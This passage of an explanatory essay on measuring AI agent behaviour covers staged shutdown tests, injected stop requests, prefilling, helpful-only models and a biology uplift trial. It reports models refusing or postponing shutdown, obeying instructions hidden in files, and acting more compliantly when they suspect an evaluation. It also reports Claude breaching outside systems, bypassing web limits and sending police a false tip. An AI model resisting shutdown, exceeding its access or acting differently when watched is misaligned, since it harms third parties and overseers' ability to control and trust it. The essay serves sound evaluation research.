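An observer can say more about new situations by assuming that the agent is not just any policy. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, suppose that the agent acts on an internal model of the world and chooses whatever that model predicts will turn out best. They then ask which choices an observer can rule out in an environment that the agent has never been in. Their main result requires the following:

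- The agent is *grounded*, which means that its beliefs about the effects of each decision in the original environment are correct.
- It always chooses the decision with the highest expected utility.
- The observer can see the utility that the agent is actually pursuing.
- The data show what happens after every possible decision, so positivity holds.

In the main example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, A and B. For the 40 percent of patients whose blood pressure is naturally at a certain level, A works half the time and B always works. For the other 60 percent, each works a third of the time. Overall, A works for 40 percent of patients and B for 60 percent, so the system prefers B.

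Now suppose that all patients also take a second drug, which brings everyone's blood pressure to that level. Nothing changes for the 40 percent who had it naturally. Nobody has seen how the other 60 percent respond to either treatment at that blood pressure, and they may differ from the first group in other ways. The system could believe that a treatment would work for none of them or for all of them. It could therefore expect A to work for anywhere between 20 and 80 percent of all patients, and B for between 40 and 100 percent. In its view, the advantage of B over A could be anything from

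$$0.4 - 0.8 = -0.4 \quad\text{to}\quad 1.0 - 0.2 = +0.8.$$

The range includes zero, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

These are the worst-case bounds from before, applied to what an agent might believe about outcomes. They narrow when the new environment is more like the old one. If 90 percent of patients had that blood pressure naturally, with the same success rates among them, the system would have to expect A to work for 45 to 55 percent of patients and B for 90 to 100 percent, so the observer could be certain that it would choose B. With these success rates, the observer can be certain whenever more than two-thirds of patients have that blood pressure naturally.

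Bellot and colleagues also relax the requirements. In the original example, if the agent's beliefs may differ from the truth by up to 0.1 on a standard measure of distance, the lowest possible advantage of B falls from −0.4 to about −0.55. If the agent pursues its own goal, which is met at least 90 percent of the time when the observed goal is, the lowest possible advantage is −0.64. Observing the agent in several environments narrows the range. But if the observer and the agent know that something about a variable will change but not how, the observer can't rule out any decision.

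These requirements exclude agents like the one that takes the shortcut through the lava. That agent behaves differently without the guardrails because its utility also depends on saving steps, and an observer who records only whether it reaches the goal safely doesn't see that part of its utility. Bellot and colleagues could predict such an agent only by assuming something about how its real goal relates to the observed one. Without such an assumption, the observer is in the position that Santos-Grueiro describes.

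The positivity requirement is an obstacle in the shutdown example. The operator would need some forced stops in the old environment to predict whether an agent that has always continued would start stopping in a new one. The operator would also have to assume that the agent's beliefs about stopping match the outcomes of those stops, even though the agent has never chosen to stop.

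## Staged tests of refusals and shutdown compliance

An evaluator can give an agent a shutdown request in a staged test and record the reply, rather than wait for a rare action to appear in a log. This measures how likely the agent is to stop. To learn what stopping leads to, the evaluator also has to make the agent stop and observe what happens. To learn what would follow if a deployed model answered a request it refuses, the evaluator has to get that answer another way and then find out what people could do with it.

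### Shutdown requests in recorded sessions

ShutdownMod, by Biyani and colleagues, starts from a recording of an AI agent at work. The test software cuts the recording off partway through, inserts a shutdown request and prompts the model under test to respond. The model can stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it, or have the software check whether a trusted operator signed the request. After a check, the model gets the result and then has to decide.

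The team used 50 tasks or sessions from each of three collections: the software benchmarks SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and SWE-chat, which contains recorded sessions of real developers working with coding agents. There were six versions of the request, including a plain instruction to stop, a production emergency, a cancelled task and a warning that the agent had nearly used up its budget. With ten positions in each recording and seven models, this comes to

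$$3 \times 50 \times 6 \times 10 \times 7 = 63{,}000 \text{ tests}.$$

On SWE-chat, the models failed to comply in 1.4 percent of tests, between the rates of 0.8 and 3.6 percent on the two benchmarks. Within these averages, rates varied widely with the wording of the request and when it was made. On Terminal-Bench 2, Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply with 27.5 percent of requests that cited a production emergency, but only 2.3 percent of those that said the task had been cancelled. Its failure rate on that benchmark also fell from 21.6 percent near the start of a recording to 2.9 percent near the end. DeepSeek V4 Pro's failure rate on SWE-bench rose from 1.6 to 6.1 percent as tasks progressed. Testing with only one wording at one point in a task could have made either model look much better or worse.

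Another model sorted the non-compliant replies by their stated reason. On Terminal-Bench 2, 39 percent described the request as suspicious, though the tested models had used the signature check in few of those cases. Another 22 percent gave priority to the task. Kimi K3 treated one budget warning as a deadline and wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget." A stated reason may not be the real cause, and about half of the non-compliant replies on SWE-bench included no reason.

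On SWE-chat, 61 percent of the non-compliant replies came after the software had confirmed the operator's signature. Some of these may have been mistakes about which command to use. In 18.5 percent of the non-compliant SWE-chat replies that the team could classify, the model agreed to stop without asking for more time but chose the command for postponing. That share was 46 percent for the plain instruction to stop.

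Fable 5 complied in all 3,000 tests on Terminal-Bench 2. But those tests used only 50 tasks. If we count tasks instead of tests, then by the rule of three, Fable 5 could still fail to comply in up to about 6 percent of similar tasks.

### Requests that an agent cannot verify

Biyani and colleagues also ran the two benchmarks with no signature and no way to check who sent the request, using about 300 tests per model on each. In another test, on Terminal-Bench 2, they hid an unauthorized request in files and query results that the agent read while working. The agent should ignore such a request, since anyone who can edit a file could have written it.

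| Model | Non-compliant, can verify | Non-compliant, cannot verify | Stopped, can verify | Stopped, cannot verify | Obeyed hidden requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 73.9% | 52.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 71.5% | 93.3% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 94.1% | 70.9% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 98.8% | 96.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 99.4% | 92.7% | 15 of 32 |
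| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 99.7% | 96.3% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 93.9% | 77.0% | 1 of 32 |

All figures are for Terminal-Bench 2. The two columns for non-compliance are not quite comparable, because the scoring rules differ. In the runs with verification, a reply that neither stopped nor continued the task counted as no decision. In the runs without it, everything except stopping counted as non-compliance. The columns for stopping are comparable. Six of the seven models stopped more often when they could verify the request, while DeepSeek stopped much less often. A fifth of DeepSeek's replies with verification counted as no decision, perhaps because it struggled with the more complicated instructions.

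On SWE-bench Verified, the same comparison of stops favors verification for five models and shows almost no difference for the other two. The check may not account for the whole effect, because the requests in those runs were also labeled as signed.

Models that stopped readily also tended to obey the hidden requests. Gemini, Grok and GPT-5.6-Sol each stopped for at least 92 percent of unverifiable requests and obeyed between 12 and 26 of the 32 hidden ones. Qwen, which stopped least, obeyed none. Training an agent only to stop more often might therefore make it easier for outsiders to halt it.

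But the trade-off isn't inevitable. The hidden requests all used the same one of the six wordings, in which a human overseer orders an emergency halt. When the team delivered that wording in the usual way, without verification, Fable 5 stopped in 96 percent of tests, but it obeyed only one of the 32 hidden copies. It seems to have judged the request by where it appeared. Each model had so few tests that small differences in the last column mean little, and even Qwen's zero is compatible with a true rate of up to 9 percent.

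### From the decision to its consequences

ShutdownMod measures only propensity. Even when the reply was to stop, no real process shut down, so the tests can't be used to estimate $m$, the unknown mean score for stopping in the running example. They also start when the request arrives, so an agent that persuaded its operator never to send one would look fully compliant.

An evaluator could measure consequences by saving a complete copy of the agent's environment when the request arrives. Software would stop the agent in one copy and let it continue in another, then score both. This gives an outcome for each action in the same task, which no ordinary log does. It requires a more exact copy than ShutdownMod needed. The SWE-chat tests, for example, restored a saved version of the developer's code but not the files exactly as they were when the request arrived. Even a perfect copy of the files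 would leave out the customers and other systems that a half-finished task might affect.

Evaluators can also start an action for the model, by writing the first words of its reply or some of its earlier steps, and see how it continues. Developers call this *prefilling*. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, that model acted destructively in 18 to 25 percent of prefilled tests in a coding tool, compared with 40 to 48 percent for Claude Opus 4.6.

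These percentages don't show how often the models would act destructively in normal use. For destructive behavior that begins in a particular way,

$$\Pr(\text{start and continue}) = \Pr(\text{start}) \times \Pr(\text{continue} \mid \text{start}),$$

and prefilling measures only the second factor. If a model begins in that way once in 100,000 tasks and continues 20 percent of the time, the result is one destructive act in 500,000 tasks. The estimate also assumes that the model treats words written by the evaluator as it would treat its own.

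### Answers from a model that does not refuse

How an evaluator can obtain a refused answer depends on what causes the refusal. Sometimes a safeguard outside the model causes it, as with Claude Fable 5. Anthropic offers the same model without the relevant safeguards under the name Claude Mythos 5. If the instructions, tools and sampling settings are the same, Mythos 5's answer to a blocked request is good evidence of what Fable 5 would have written.

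Developers cannot switch off a refusal that comes from training as they would a separate safeguard, so they make a *helpful-only* version of the model, trained to follow instructions without refusing. Anthropic included one in its evaluation of influence campaigns for the Claude Mythos 5.1 system card, published in September 2026.

A helpful-only version has been through different training, so its answers can stand in for the deployed model's only under certain assumptions. Let $\pi_D$ be the deployed model and $\pi_H$ the helpful-only version. The main assumption is that

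$$\pi_D(y \mid x, \text{answers}) = \pi_H(y \mid x, \text{answers}),$$

which means that if the deployed model did answer request $x$, its answers would have the same distribution. The two must also have the same tools, and the evaluator must test the requests that people would actually send.

The assumption could fail in either direction. Training a model not to refuse might damage some of its other abilities, so the evaluator would underestimate what the deployed model could do. The evaluator could also overestimate it, if users can get answers from the deployed model only with elaborate tricks that make those answers worse. To check, an evaluator could compare the two versions on harmless questions of similar difficulty, which both will answer. Similar scores would make the assumption more plausible, but they wouldn't prove that it holds for the refused questions.

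A model's good answers may still be of little use to people. Developers study this with *uplift trials*, which compare how well people do with and without a model's help. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview lists two such trials for biological risks, one on virology protocols and one on a catastrophic scenario. It also lists automated tests and expert red teaming, in which specialists try to draw out dangerous help.

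### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Because a written plan can look convincing and still fail in the laboratory, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, had people do the physical work. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. The 76 people in one group could use the internet but no language models, and the 77 in the other could use both.

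Over eight weeks, the participants had up to 39 sessions of four hours each to attempt five tasks. Together, the tasks used harmless materials to imitate the procedure for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

The trial used mid-2025 models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 series, Google's Gemini 2.5 series, and several OpenAI models, including o3 and GPT-4.5. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 became available to participants in the last weeks. All the models ran without *safety classifiers*, the filters that block dangerous requests and answers. Switching off these filters doesn't remove refusals learned in training, so the trial measures the help people got from models that may still have refused some questions.

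Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6 percent). The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells, where 68.8 percent succeeded with the models and 55.3 percent without. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The group with models did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

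The trial's results are compatible with the models having doubled the completion rate. So few people finished that the 95 percent interval for the difference, calculated by a standard method for small samples, runs from about −10 to +7 percentage points. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8 and 40.4 percent. With the rate they saw in the internet group, they calculate that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

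Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model fitted after the trial. It estimates that access to language models makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62. This range rules out a very large effect, but only for novices using these models in a laboratory that others had already equipped. They warn against using the trial as a worst-case estimate. The language models tested are now well over a year old, so the result puts no useful upper limit on what a novice could do with a current model.

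### When experiments and simulated answers are enough

Repeating an eight-week trial for every new model would be slow and expensive. It would be much easier to have each new model answer the same questions and apply what earlier experiments showed about answers of that kind. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026) work out when this is valid in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*.

Usage logs alone are not enough, because users choose their own models. If developers with the hardest problems favored one coding assistant, for example, its recorded success rate would understate how good it is. Jin and Syrgkanis combine two other sources. One is a small experiment that gives people outputs from randomly chosen models and records the outcomes. The other is a simulator that reruns each model on stored requests to show which outputs it tends to give.

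Let $x$ be a request, $a$ a model, $M$ its output and $Y$ the outcome on a scale from 0 to 1. The experiment gives $r^*(x,m)$, the average outcome when people with request $x$ receive output $m$. The value of model $a$ for that request is then

$$q(x,a) = E_{M \sim p_{\text{sim}}(\cdot \mid x,a)}\big[\,r^*(x,M)\,\big],$$

where $p_{\text{sim}}$ is the distribution of outputs in the simulator. The theorem assumes the following:

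- The experiment assigns models at random.
- The simulator gives the outputs that the model would give in real use, and all of them could also occur in the experiment.
- The same output leads to the same distribution of outcomes, for a given request and user, in the experiment and in real use.
- The model affects the outcome only through its output, and unrecorded facts about the user don't affect that output.
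- To average over all requests, the experiment must also draw them from the population of interest.

Under these assumptions, the usage log isn't needed to identify the value. The log can still make the estimate more precise, though none of the six estimation methods that Jin and Syrgkanis compared was best in every test.

As a hypothetical example, suppose people complete a task 15 percent of the time after a vague answer and 40 percent of the time after a detailed one. If the simulator shows that a model gives vague answers 70 percent of the time and detailed ones 30 percent of the time, the expected completion rate is

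$$0.7 \times 0.15 + 0.3 \times 0.40 = 0.225.$$

Suppose a newer model gives vague answers half the time and otherwise gives expert guidance of a kind nobody received in the experiment. The vague answers contribute 0.075 to the completion rate, and the others could contribute anything from 0 to 0.50, so the rate lies between 7.5 and 57.5 percent. The positivity condition applies again here, to outputs instead of actions. If every model in the experiment refused a question, the consequences of answering it would remain unknown, however many answers the simulator produced.

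The fourth assumption also restricts the theorem to a single exchange. In a conversation, what the user asks next depends on their skill and on the previous answer. The novices with language models in the laboratory trial sent an average of 23 prompts a day. Running a newer model on those stored prompts wouldn't show what the novices would have asked it or how much further they would have got, because they wrote the prompts after reading an older model's replies. The same applies to an agent that works for many steps after an operator's first message.

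### Tests that look like tests

A staged test predicts behavior in real use only if the model behaves the same way in both. Biyani and colleagues asked two other language models to estimate the probability that each transcript came from an evaluation. With the shutdown request included, the average estimate was 0.95 for SWE-bench, 0.98 for Terminal-Bench and 0.79 for SWE-chat. The average for real deployment transcripts from a separate collection was 0.81, so the average estimates did little to distinguish the SWE-chat tests from real use.

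However, much of the evidence of staging came from the request itself. Without the request, estimates for the SWE-chat recordings averaged only 0.43. The estimates also come from outside judges, so they don't show what the tested models noticed.

A model can behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. Upstox, an Indian broker that also publishes news, reported that Claude Opus 4.6 reasoned explicitly about whether it was in training or under evaluation. Anthropic found that this had a "moderate effect" on the model's behavior, generally making it more compliant with safety expectations, but did not think it was hiding important problems. A shutdown test on such a model would tend to overestimate how often it complies with shutdown in real use.

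A test presented as a simulation could instead overestimate how often a model does harm in ordinary use, because the model may take actions that it would avoid if it believed they had real effects. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cybersecurity tests in which Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access. A configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet, and it gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. Anthropic found that Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that the internet was real, and that it was reckless in pursuing its task.

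The search for these incidents also shows how much a rate depends on what the evaluator counts. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts, selected 9.2 million for closer review after a first pass for signs of internet access, and found four incidents. If most of the other transcripts came from runs without internet access, no such incident could have happened in them, and counting them understates the rate for models with access.

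### Live tests and real harm

Connecting a test to the real world removes doubt about whether a simulation is accurate, but it puts people at risk who never agreed to take part. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access while testing whether it could retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with the usual cybersecurity safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of the 43 runs and affected real people and organizations. If the runs were independent, this puts the rate for that test between about 11 and 35 percent. The institute no longer enables internet access by default in its cyber tests.

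In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* reported four kinds of unintended action by Claude on real websites, outside cybersecurity tests. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on a web-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic said the cases it had found so far had minimal real-world impact, and it considered them much less severe than the earlier cybersecurity incidents.

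According to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), one of the forms Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted gave a police department a tip about a homicide. The tip began, "I may have information regarding this case," and described seeing someone who matched the description. The evaluators would have learned just as much about how prone the model is to do this from the same behavior on a copy of the website, without sending the police a false lead.

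Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published in August, describes another protection, a classifier that detects attempts to escape a test environment or unexpected internet access, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Both measures seem sensible, but they also create missing data, because the record will show that the model tried to do something but not what would have followed. Evaluators who need to know the consequences could build copies of websites that respond as the originals do, or work with organizations that agree to take part.

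### What an evaluation report should state

A reader of an evaluation needs to know which of the missing observations the test supplied. That takes four pieces of information, shown here for the shutdown tests and the laboratory trial:

| | Biyani and colleagues | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Situations covered | 150 recorded software tasks or sessions, six wordings of the request | 153 novices, five tasks in an equipped laboratory, mid-2025 models |
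| Actions observed | Replies to the request, with no task commands carried out | Physical work by people with and without access to the models |
| Main assumptions | The models respond to a recording as they would in live work | The harmless tasks are as hard as the dangerous ones they imitate |
| Range left open | The outcome of stopping could be anything on the scoring scale | A change in completion of −10 to +7 percentage points, with no useful limit for newer models |

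The report should give propensities and consequences separately, and count attempted, blocked and completed actions separately. It should explain how it scored unclear replies, which changed the result for DeepSeek V4 Pro by 20 percentage points, and give the number of separate tasks as well as the number of replies. If the test used a different model from the deployed one, the report should say how the two differ and which safeguards were on. It should also say what the model had been told about its situation.

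In the running example, suppose the operator can make working copies of 1,700 of the 2,000 tasks with a shutdown request. The other 300 involve live systems that the operator can't copy. Software stops the agent in a random 100 of the copies, and the mean score is 0.78, with a 95 percent margin of at most about 0.10. The operator could report the result as follows:

- **Situations covered:** 100 tasks chosen at random from the 1,700 that could be copied. The test did not cover the other 300.
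- **Actions observed:** 100 forced stops, each with a score. The agent itself never chose to stop.
- **Assumptions:** stopping in a copy scores the same as stopping in the original task, people don't change when they send requests, and no score falls outside the range from 0 to 1.
- **Range left open:** the mean score for stopping in all 2,000 tasks is between about 0.58 and 0.90. Switching to a policy that stops when asked would change the total value by between −0.004 and +0.059.

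The operator still couldn't quite rule out a small loss. Testing 200 copies instead of 100 would be just enough to rule it out, if the mean score stayed the same. But testing more copies, however many, wouldn't show what happens when the agent stops in the 300 tasks that involve live systems.
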